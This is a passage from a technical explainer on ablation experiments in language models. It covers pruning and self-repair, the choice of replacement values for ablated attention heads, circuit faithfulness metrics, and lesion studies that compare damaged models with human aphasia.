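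The main task used 300 sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence stops after "John gave a drink to". The model passes if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so guessing would score 50%. In a second task, the model had to give a plausible year in which an event ended, given the year it began. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured perplexity on a collection of simple stories.

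| Version of GPT-2 | Perplexity | Names | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11.5 | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| Without 30% of heads, chosen by size | 23.4 | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| Without 30% of neurons, chosen by size | 74.6 | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Without 30% of heads, chosen at random | 140.1 | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| Without 70% of neurons, chosen by size | 18,934 | 42.2% | 0.0% |

The model in the third row is less damaged than the one in the fourth by perplexity (74.6 against 140.1), but it did worse on both tasks. Its 17.7% on the names is far below what guessing would give, which on 300 independent sentences is nearly always between 44% and 56%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong person. On average, its logit for the repeated name was 2.475 higher than for the right one, which makes "John" about 12 times as probable as "Mary".

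Accuracy can mislead here too. Removing 70% of the neurons instead of 30% raised the score on names from 17.7% to 42.2%, although the model's perplexity was now 18,934. The score rose because the model had lost its consistent preference for the wrong name and moved closer to guessing, not because it had regained any ability.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that output measures can miss damage inside a model and that testers should also examine the internal components that carry out a task. One small model is enough to support part of this conclusion, because it shows that perplexity can rank damaged models in the wrong order, as it did in both tasks.

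The rest of the conclusion needs more evidence. Perplexity did reflect the damage, since it rose more than sixfold, and an accuracy test on the names revealed the reversal without any analysis of the model's internals. All 300 sentences came from 15 templates, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The random prunings used one seed, and another seed might have given a perplexity other than 140.1.

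The explanation for the reversal is also uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that the pruning removed the largest neurons, which supply the attention heads with information about names and positions, but they describe a method that removes the neurons with the smallest weights. They did no retraining after pruning, and they acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to larger models. It is therefore still unclear how often pruning reverses a model's choices rather than weakening them.

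### Building a prompt set

To test the claim that a model can still do arithmetic without layers 20 to 24, a tester should use prompts that cover every kind of task the claim includes, such as the four operations, small and large numbers, bare sums and word problems. The tester should report each kind separately, because a single average could hide the loss of one of them. A broader claim, such as that the layers are redundant, needs a broader set that includes maths, code and function calling, since these have proved fragile even when MMLU scores held up.

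The difficulty of the tests matters as much as their coverage. If the intact model scores close to chance, as Llama-3.2-1B does with 32% on the four-option knowledge test, its score can barely fall. If it easily gets everything right, it may lose much of its ability before the score changes. Tests of varying difficulty, with intact scores of perhaps 50% to 90%, leave room to see changes in both directions. The severity of the ablation also needs adjusting. When Dhoka and colleagues removed four of Llama's layers, five of the six capabilities dropped to their chance level, so the researchers removed only two layers instead and could then compare the damage.

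Choosing questions by how the intact model does on them can make a harmless ablation look harmful. Suppose a model samples its answers and has a 70% chance of getting each question right. A tester asks it 1,000 questions and keeps the 700 it happened to get right. After an ablation with no effect, the model will get about 490 of those right, so its score will seem to have fallen from 100% to 70%. The tester can avoid this by running the intact model again on the chosen questions and using only the new scores as the baseline.

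The tester should choose several wordings of each question in advance and give the same ones to both models. For multiple-choice questions, this includes changing the order of the options. The tester shouldn't count three wordings of one sum as three independent questions, because they all test the same sum.

Where possible, the set should include each question twice, once with fixed options and once requiring a written answer. If only the written score falls, the model may still be able to recognise the right answer but not produce it. Recording unreadable answers separately from wrong ones also helps. After pruning, Llama-3.2-1B produced readable JSON for only 10% of the structured-output prompts, so most of its failures there were answers whose content could not be checked.

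Finally, some test questions must be held back until every choice is final, including which layers to remove. Suppose a tester tries removing 20 different blocks of layers, each of which really lowers accuracy by 3 points, and measures each effect with an independent random error of about 3 points. The best-looking block will on average appear about 5.6 points better than it is, so a real loss of 3 points will look like a gain of 2.6. Retesting that block on new questions would remove this advantage, because the errors that raised its first score are unlikely to recur.

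## Switching off attention heads: backup parts and the choice of replacement value

If switching off one attention head changes no scores on a well-chosen prompt set, the head may be idle, or later components may have made up for its loss within the same run, which researchers call self-repair. The result also depends on the value that replaces the head's output, because later components always receive some value, even if it is zero.

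### Layers that take over

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named their finding after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they took the intact model's most probable next token and calculated how much each layer added to that token's logit. They then ablated all the attention heads in one layer by replacing their output with the output from other prompts, and repeated the calculation for the later layers.

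For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the leading token's logit by less than the layer had contributed. The drop should be at least as large as the contribution, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disturb later layers. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed much more than before. Many late MLPs, which lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

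Other researchers had already noticed "backup" heads in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But DeepMind's model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

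McGrath and colleagues use three terms from causal inference to distinguish a component's own contribution from the overall effect of removing it. The *direct effect* of an ablation is the change in a logit when the experimenter holds all other components at their original outputs. The *total effect* is the change when later components can react. The *indirect effect* is the change due only to those reactions, which the experimenter measures by restoring the component's own output while keeping the later components' outputs as they were after the ablation.

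Take the Colosseum prompt from the first section again, where the logits are 2 for "Rome", 1 for "Italy" and 0 for "the". Suppose that head A contributes 2 logits to "Rome" and that later components react when it is gone:

| Source of the logit for "Rome" | Intact | Head A ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1.0 |
| A late MLP | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
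| Everything else | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The direct effect is −2, the indirect effect is +1.5 and the total effect is −0.5. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only if the final normalisation stays fixed. The probability of "Rome" falls from 0.665 to 0.547, so it is still the most probable token and greedy decoding still picks it. A tester who looked only at the answer would think head A was irrelevant, although it contributed more to "Rome" than any other component.

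The direct effect alone can also mislead, so a tester needs to measure the total effect too. In DeepMind's model, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the logits, because those layers mainly supply information that later layers need.

### Single heads and single tokens

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary training text instead, using up to a million tokens per model. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as

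self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's own contribution)

For head A this is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 logits.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so the right token's logit still fell slightly on average. It also varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the head's contribution to a token's logit had no clear relation to how much that logit fell when the head was removed. One prompt is therefore a poor test of whether a head is idle, just as it is a poor test of whether an ablation did damage.

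Rushing and Nanda often found that a few neurons did much of the repair, but different prompts involved different neurons, so a head does not always have a fixed backup. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

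### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair involves no backup part at all. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the final running sum by a number S that is proportional to the sum's size. A head that pushes in the same direction as the rest of the model makes the sum larger, so without the head S shrinks to S′. Dividing by a smaller number makes everything that remains larger. If nothing else reacts, Rushing and Nanda show that

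change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this figure both as a share of the self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect. For head A, 30% of the self-repair would be 0.45 logits, and 30% of the direct effect would be 0.6. They calculated the figure from the direct effect, capping each token's percentage between 0 and 100, and they advise treating the result as a rough indication.

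This kind of repair can raise the right token's logit, but it can't reverse an answer flip. The final normalisation scales all the competing logits by the same factor, apart from any fixed offsets, so their order stays the same. A tester who measures only the right token's logit could therefore mistake rescaling for a recovered ability.

### Removing several heads together

If head B can stand in for head A, ablating both should reveal it. In the example, removing B alone costs 0.1 logits and removing A alone costs 0.5. If the MLP still reacts as before, removing both leaves "Rome" with a logit of 0.4, a loss of 1.6. "Italy" now leads, with a probability of 0.52. The useful quantity is the extra damage from the combination:

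extra damage = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B) = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in the first layer of a transformer that scored 84.3% on a test task:

| Heads set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Head 3 | 83.1% |
| Head 6 | 80.7% |
| Head 14 | 77.2% |
| Head 15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four other heads from the same layer | 84.7% |

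Removing the four heads one at a time caused losses that add up to 36.6 points, but removing them together caused a loss of 69.2 points. The matched control rules out the possibility that removing any four heads would have this effect.

But the table doesn't prove that the heads back each other up. Suppose the right token leads by 3 logits and four heads each contribute 1 logit to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves the answer right, and removing all four makes it wrong, even though no head has changed what it does. Accuracy falls only when the lead disappears. Measuring logits instead would separate the two explanations, because if the contributions simply add up, removing all four heads would reduce the lead by the sum of the individual reductions.

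GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and far too many larger groups to test them all. A sensible way to choose groups is to start with heads that have a large direct effect but a small total effect, then look for heads in later layers whose contributions grow when the first ones are removed.

But removing more heads does not always do more damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. For 83% of the heads in the median group, restoring that head alone ended the aphasia-like writing. However, a classifier then labelled 80% of the answers as scrambled text and only 13% as ordinary speech.

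### Checking that the right head is off

All these experiments rely on the code ablating the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that did not. GPT-2's attention step places the heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code set a head-sized slice to zero after this mixing, so it removed only a small part of each head's output.

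Huang compared the faulty method with the correct one, which zeroes the slice before the mixing. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the damage measured by the two methods was almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The faulty method still changed the model's output, so comparing the output before and after ablation would not have exposed the mistake. Huang's program checks before each run that the ablation changes only the intended numbers and that switching it off restores the original output exactly.

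With the correct method, Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for heads drawn at random from the same layers. The intact model got 99.5% of these prompts right, so measuring only accuracy could have missed many such losses. Huang acknowledges that this result is weaker because every ablation set the head's output to zero, a value that may never have occurred in training.

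### Four values to put in a head's place

Let h(x) be a head's output on prompt x, and let M(x, v) be the model's prediction when the experimenter replaces that output with v. These are the main choices of v:

| Method | Replacement value v | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | the average of h(x′) over a reference set of prompts | What happens if the head's output stops varying with the prompt? |
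| Resample ablation | h(x′) for a prompt x′ drawn at random from the reference set | What happens if the head supplies information about the wrong prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | the constant v that brings M(x, v) closest to M(x), on average over the prompts | How well could the model manage without the head's information about the prompt? |

Suppose one number in a head's output is always between 9 and 11, depending on the prompt, and the later components adjusted to a value of about 10 during training. Mean ablation sets the number to 10, which removes only the variation. Zero ablation also removes the 10 itself, which carries no information about any particular prompt. Much of the resulting damage may come from giving the later components a value far from the one they adjusted to, so the damage alone does not show that the model needed the information in the head.

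Mean ablation can also insert a value that never occurs. If a number is always close to −5 or +5, for example, its mean might be 0. Resample ablation avoids this by using an output that the head produces on another prompt, but that output may contradict everything else the model has computed about the current prompt. Suppose a model has to name which of three sports an athlete plays, and one head supplies all its information about the athlete. Under mean ablation, its accuracy may fall to chance, about one third. If the replacement comes from a prompt about a tennis player, the model will answer "tennis" and may be wrong about every footballer.

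Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the head's information about the prompt, and spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can give later components wrong information or a combination of values they have never received. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information, so any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation starts from the mean and adjusts it step by step to look for the constant that does the least harm. No random replacement can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the average damage over many values can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

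Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the task of choosing the right name. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage the usual methods measured was spoofing.

Optimal ablation has its own drawback. It searches for the best constant using prompts from the task under study, so the constant can contain whatever those prompts have in common. If the right answer were always "Rome", a constant that favours "Rome" would hide the loss of a head that the model needed to find that answer.

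However, zero and mean ablation often agree. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, examined the individual numbers in heads' outputs and found that most vary around zero, so their means are close to zero. When they ablated a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with means and to 48.0% with zeros. Resampling reduced accuracy much further, to between 17.9% and 27.0%, but this was an extreme form of resampling because the replacements came from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text. Zero and mean ablation may still disagree about a particular head, since these results combine the effects of ablating thousands of numbers.

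### A head that mattered only under zero

An amateur experimenter with a home graphics card found such a disagreement in Gemma-2-2B, another of Google's small open models. The experimenter had trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 12. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into learned features. One of the 16,000 features responded when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. To find which head drove this feature, the experimenter ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences in which a pair of tokens began to repeat.

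| Head ablated | Change in the feature with zero | Change with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The experimenter had half-written an article about a connection between head 3 and the feature, based on the zero-ablation results. The confidence intervals for heads 3 and 6 did not overlap. But more prompts and tighter intervals could not have revealed the problem, because they would only have measured the effect of zero ablation more precisely.

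The experimenter cautions that this result comes from one layer of one model, that the effect sizes come from a single run, and that the sequences were artificial. The experiment did not include resample ablation. The mean-ablation result could also arise if many heads each contributed a little, or if other heads could replace head 3. The two methods did agree on another feature, which seemed to respond to parallel phrasing and fell by about 30% under both when the experimenter ablated head 6.

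The mean-ablation result doesn't rule out a role for head 3, either. The experimenter calculated the mean over the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals "something is repeating" in roughly the same way on all of them, the signal is part of the mean, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Zero ablation removes it, along with anything else the head always adds. It would be better to calculate the mean over similar sequences without repetitions. If the feature then fell sharply, head 3 would be supplying the signal. If it did not, the 57% drop would more likely be caused by the zero value itself.

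### How analytic choices change a circuit

The same difficulty affects claims about circuits, which are groups of components and connections that supposedly carry out a task together. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains, which they call its faithfulness. For the task of choosing between two names, the measure is

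faithfulness = (right name's logit − wrong name's logit, circuit only) / (the same difference, intact model)

The original paper on GPT-2 small's circuit for this task reported a faithfulness of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same and varied the test. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. When they ablated connections separately at each token position, which is closest to how the original paper describes the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favored the right name by a wider margin than the whole model did.

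Miller and colleagues also found that the published circuit's score changed substantially depending on whether they averaged across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two separate percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Scores on individual prompts also varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the intact model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

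Some of these discrepancies reflect real differences in what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a short program, so every step of its computation was known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential. Both results are correct, and whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

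In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often such choices change a conclusion. Before the main experiment, Mahale published a plan that listed options for seven choices, including the search method, the replacement value, the measure of success and the random seed. All the options came from existing software. Mahale then searched for the names circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of these options, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement gave the rough number of components in the circuit and whether they were mostly in early, middle or late layers.

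Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, two picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, was that the behaviour depended on many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common, at 28%, was that it depended on a few components, mostly in late layers.

The 73% figure overstates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and the statements mention size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored the part about size, the disagreement fell to 27%. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38%, so the searches had found something real. Still, two competent analysts would disagree about where in the model the behaviour lies in more than a quarter of cases.

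Fixing the replacement method would not have solved the problem, because it lowered the original 73.2% only to 70.1%, while fixing the measure of success lowered it to 59.4%. However, the replacement method and the choice of alternative prompts together strongly affected the size of the circuits. Changing the seed made almost no difference.

The sample of statements is also uneven. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit under the planned threshold, and 52% of the rest used the same one of the four measures of success. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned to repeat it on a second model but had not yet done so. It also concerns automated searches for whole circuits, so it doesn't show that simpler results, such as the damage from removing a few heads, would change as often.

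### Findings that held under more than one method

Some simpler results depend much less on the replacement value. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on the GSM8K maths problems by 40.6% when their outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of questions. Removing five random heads lowered the score by about 6%. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct kept their selective effects under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation (resampling from a closely matched prompt), although some effects were about three times as large under one method as under another.

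The choice of replacement value mattered more in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models adapt to less widely used languages. The researchers measured faithfulness by ablating every head outside a chosen group, and the results varied more when they used zeros instead of means. In one model, keeping only one group of heads on preserved most of the accuracy, but removing that group did much less harm than removing the main circuit.

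A likely reason for the contrast is the number of heads replaced. Removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B leaves more than a thousand others with their normal outputs, so the later layers still receive mostly normal inputs. A faithfulness test replaces most of the heads at once, so abnormal inputs accumulate. Large effects are also less sensitive to the choice of method. If two methods differ by 4 points, switching between them could eliminate a 3-point loss but not a 40-point one.

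### Choosing the method before seeing the result

A tester should therefore choose one main replacement method to suit the question before running the ablation, and also report results from at least one other. An engineer who wants to delete a head to save computing time should use zero ablation, because a deleted head adds nothing. A researcher who wants to know whether a head carries information about the prompt should use mean or resample ablation, with reference prompts that differ in that information but are otherwise as similar as possible. The plan should name the reference set, since a different set gives a different mean. Resample ablation also needs many draws per prompt. McGrath and colleagues used 15 and still saw large differences between individual replacements.

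The tester should use the same prompts and scoring for the second method, and run both methods on the matched controls. If both methods show clearly more damage than the controls, the conclusion doesn't depend on the replacement value. If only the main method does, the tester should report the narrower claim that "setting this head to zero lowers the score" rather than "the model depends on this head's information". Trying four methods and publishing the one with the largest effect would repeat the mistake of trying five prompts and publishing the worst answer, and would require a statistical correction for the number of tests.

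If neither method shows any damage, the tester still can't conclude that the head does nothing. They should measure its direct effect and, if that is large, ablate the head again together with the later components whose contributions grew when it was ablated.

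## Finding out which ability was lost

Even when an ablation does far more harm than matched controls under several replacement values, we may not know which ability the model has lost. Neurologists have faced a similar problem since the nineteenth century, when they began to infer what parts of the brain do from patients with damage, or lesions, there. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) applies neurologists' methods to language models. Aphasia takes several forms. Some patients speak haltingly and leave out small words, while others speak fluently but make little sense.

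### From strange text to counted symptoms

The researchers ablated one weight matrix at a time in five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. Every layer has seven such matrices. In the attention step, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a head copies from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. In the MLP, the gate and up matrices produce the neurons' activations, and the down matrix (the down projection) contains the super weights. The researchers zeroed 0% (the intact model), 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a matrix's weights.

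Each version of each model answered the same 20 prompts with greedy decoding and a limit of 80 tokens. The prompts came from a test that Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) adapted from a clinical one and describe in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*. Depending on the prompt, the model had to describe its first job, repeat the word "catastrophe", pick the animal with a mane from a list of six words, or say whether babysitters watch babies.

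Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked each of 21 symptoms as present or absent in every answer. The symptoms include perseveration (repeating the same thing), neologisms (invented words) and the omission of words such as "the" and "of". For example, one ablated model called a cutting tool a "kneec", which counted as a neologism. A loop like the one in the blog experiment counts as perseveration, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether it shows a loss of creativity. A symptom's rate is the share of answers that contain it, and the 21 rates together make up the model's symptom profile.

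Because the researchers tested several levels of damage, they did not have to guess how much would be informative. A symptom is also less likely to be due to chance if it becomes more common as more weights are removed.

The study covers 112,426 scored outputs from ablated models, including duplicates. The main comparison uses 44,527 answers, with duplicates removed, all to the same 20 prompts.

### How far to trust the judge

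To check Gemini's marks, Roll and colleagues asked five speech-language pathologists to mark 561 texts, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from ablated models. Two or three of the pathologists independently marked each of 82 of these texts, so their agreement could be measured.

The percentage of matching marks is a poor measure when symptoms are rare. If two people each mark a symptom in a random 10% of texts without reading them, they will still agree on 82% of the texts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

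κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 91% of the texts, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa, weighted by how often each symptom occurred, was 0.286 between experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority vote. So Gemini did about as well as a person, but the experts themselves agreed poorly. An unweighted average over the symptoms would have given 0.061 for the experts and 0.794 for Gemini, because some symptoms never occurred in the 82 texts. Gemini scored 1 on each of those by never marking it, while the experts got a zero or no value.

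Other model judges varied in how closely they agreed with Gemini. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, matched Gemini on 93.6% of marks for 300 outputs, but kappa was only 0.455. For a Qwen model, kappa was 0.026, so its agreement with Gemini was close to chance.

An inaccurate judge does not make a study worthless. If it makes errors at the same rates in both groups of texts, then

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

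Sensitivity is the share of real cases the judge marks, and specificity is the share of symptom-free texts it leaves unmarked. If sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 95% in both groups, a true difference of 20 percentage points shows up as 11. A large sample can make this smaller difference detectable. But if the judge is stricter with one group, it can produce a difference where none exists, and a larger sample won't correct that.

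Hiding from judges which model wrote each answer, which the blog experiment did not do, reduces this risk for both human and model judges. File names and the instructions to a model judge must not reveal it either. Answers from intact and ablated models should be mixed in random order. Otherwise, if the ablated answers come last and the judge has gradually become stricter, their lower scores will look like damage. A model judge that compares two answers side by side should see each pair in both orders, in case it favours one position.

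The rubric should define each symptom and give an example, as the battery's instructions to Gemini do. Judges can tell that a string of 80 commas came from a damaged model even when the labels are hidden, so the rubric should cover things they can point to, such as a repeated sentence, rather than overall quality. At least two people should independently mark a share of the texts, including some from ablated models, and the tester should report their agreement on each symptom.

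### What the profiles showed

Damage to attention and damage to MLPs produced almost equally many symptoms. At least one appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention ablations and 59.4% after MLP ablations. To compare the mix of symptoms, Roll and colleagues measured the distance between the two profiles:

distance = √( sum over symptoms of (rate after MLP ablation − rate after attention ablation)² )

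If two ablations differ by 3 points on one rate and 4 points on another, and are equal on the rest, the distance between them is 5 points. The researchers compared ablations only within the same model, layer and severity. The five models have 90 layers in total, and each was tested at four severities, which gave 360 matched groups. The average distance was 3.73 points, with a 95% interval from 2.45 to 5.66, and it rose to 8.05 points for matrices that lost all their weights.

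A distance of this kind is never negative, so noise alone makes it larger than zero. It is therefore better to compare it with the distances from other divisions of the seven matrices than with zero. There are 35 ways to divide them into groups of three and four, and the division into MLP and attention gave the largest distance. The median for the other 34 was 1.16 points.

The difference is real but too small to diagnose an individual model. The researchers trained a program to tell from a single condition's profile whether attention or an MLP had lost weights. On models that were not used to train it, the program was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each profile combined the answers to as many as 20 prompts, so a single answer provides much less evidence.

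It is also unclear which symptoms distinguish attention damage from MLP damage. The paper's summary associates attention damage with problems of fluency, but in its matched comparison, false starts, a fluency symptom, were more common after MLP ablations. When Gemma 4 judged the same sample of answers as Gemini, the distance between the two groups was about as large, but the individual symptoms tended to differ in the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.38). Simple properties of the text that need no judge, such as the share of different words, also distinguished the groups and are better evidence of a difference.

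A symptom list made for patients also has gaps when applied to a language model. In one experiment, researchers removed the gate matrices from the first 13 layers of Gemma, and its answers shrank from about 27 words to a single string of punctuation. Removing an equal number of random weights left answers at roughly their normal length or slightly longer. Word counts detected the collapse, but the symptom list did not, since 90% of answers had at least one symptom after the targeted removal and 97% did after the random one.

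To compare the models with people, Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers. The table shows how common the symptoms in each group were, on average, when people told stories and when models answered open-ended prompts.

| Symptom group | People | Ablated models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
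| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Speech sounds | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loops, set phrases, off-topic answers | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The other columns only make sense when compared with the last one. Ablated models produced loops and off-topic answers more than twice as often as people did, but intact models did so almost as often as ablated ones. On average, most of the "symptoms" were there before the ablation. The ablated column hides some severe cases because it combines them with milder ones, including many ablations in layers where they had almost no effect. Greedy decoding also encourages loops. The loops after gate ablations disappeared in one test that used a repetition penalty and some random sampling.

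The difference between attention and MLP ablations does not depend on these existing symptoms, because both start from the same intact models. The difference also barely changed when the researchers subtracted the intact models' symptom rates.

Roll and colleagues' comparison with people does count against the stronger claim in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) that damaged models reproduce clinical types of aphasia. They found one resemblance that held up after correction for the number of comparisons, between models with damaged key matrices and people whose main difficulty is finding words, with a cosine similarity of 0.81. But the same models had a similarity of 0.70 to healthy speakers, so most of the resemblance was not specific to aphasia. Among the texts that the experts had marked, 50 of the 306 from people fitted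 a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 from models.

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a more positive result for picture naming. In a model that can process images, particular lesions reproduced the naming errors of individual stroke patients, although the model too rarely confused words that sound alike. The two results are compatible because a lesion that matches a given patient can exist even if most lesions produce nothing like aphasia.

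The symptoms also depended on the depth of the damage. Grammar symptoms peaked after damage to the earliest layers, while false starts and sound errors peaked after damage about 60% of the way through the model. Beyond about 70%, ablations caused hardly any symptoms. The map behind this result scales every symptom to its own peak, so the very rare sound errors look as prominent as the common loops. The result also doesn't show that the last layers are unnecessary, because none of the 20 prompts requires a calculation, and Gromov and colleagues found that maths scores fell as soon as they removed deep layers.

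### When a drop only means that the task is harder

Suppose ablation A lowers a model's arithmetic score from 85% to 45%, but its grammar score only from 90% to 87%. A may have removed something specific to arithmetic, or arithmetic may be a more fragile ability that declines first after damage anywhere in the model. The layer-pruning results suggest that the second explanation is a serious possibility, since maths collapsed in all four model families that Dhoka and colleagues pruned.

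Neuropsychologists deal with this by looking for a second patient with the opposite pattern. The equivalent here is an ablation B that harms grammar and spares arithmetic:

| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 85% |
| After ablation A | 87% | 45% |
| After ablation B | 55% | 82% |

This is a double dissociation. Suppose that both scores depend only on how damaged the model is overall, and that more damage never raises a score. Arithmetic is worse after A than after B, so A must have done more damage. But grammar is worse after B than after A, so B must have done more damage. Both cannot be true, so general damage alone can't explain the table, however fragile arithmetic is.

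A double dissociation does not prove that the model has a separate module for each ability. Roll and colleagues cite simulations that Plaut and Shallice published in 1993, in which graded damage to a neural network produced this kind of pattern without separate modules. Suppose component X adds 3 logits to the right answer on grammar prompts and 1 on arithmetic prompts, while component Y adds 1 on grammar prompts and 3 on arithmetic prompts. The best wrong answer always has 2 logits. Removing X leaves the right answer with 1 logit on grammar prompts, so the model gets them wrong, and 3 on arithmetic prompts, so it gets them right. Removing Y does the reverse. The result is a perfect double dissociation, even though both components contribute to both tasks.

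When a program runs thousands of ablations, some pair will probably show a crossed pattern by chance, so the tester needs to confirm the result on new prompts, as with the choice of layers to remove. Failing to find a double dissociation is also weak evidence, because the right ablation may be one that nobody has tried.

### Separate neurons for grammar and physics

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports a large-scale search for such patterns, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. When intact, they scored 81% to 85% on average in every domain, so differences in difficulty are less likely to explain the results.

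Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "the key" and "the keys", which take "is" and "are". For every neuron, the researchers multiplied the change in its activation between the two prompts by a gradient, which estimates how strongly the neuron affects the choice of answer. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other prompt in the pair, and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks. Doing this for all 46 tasks gave 2,070 combinations.

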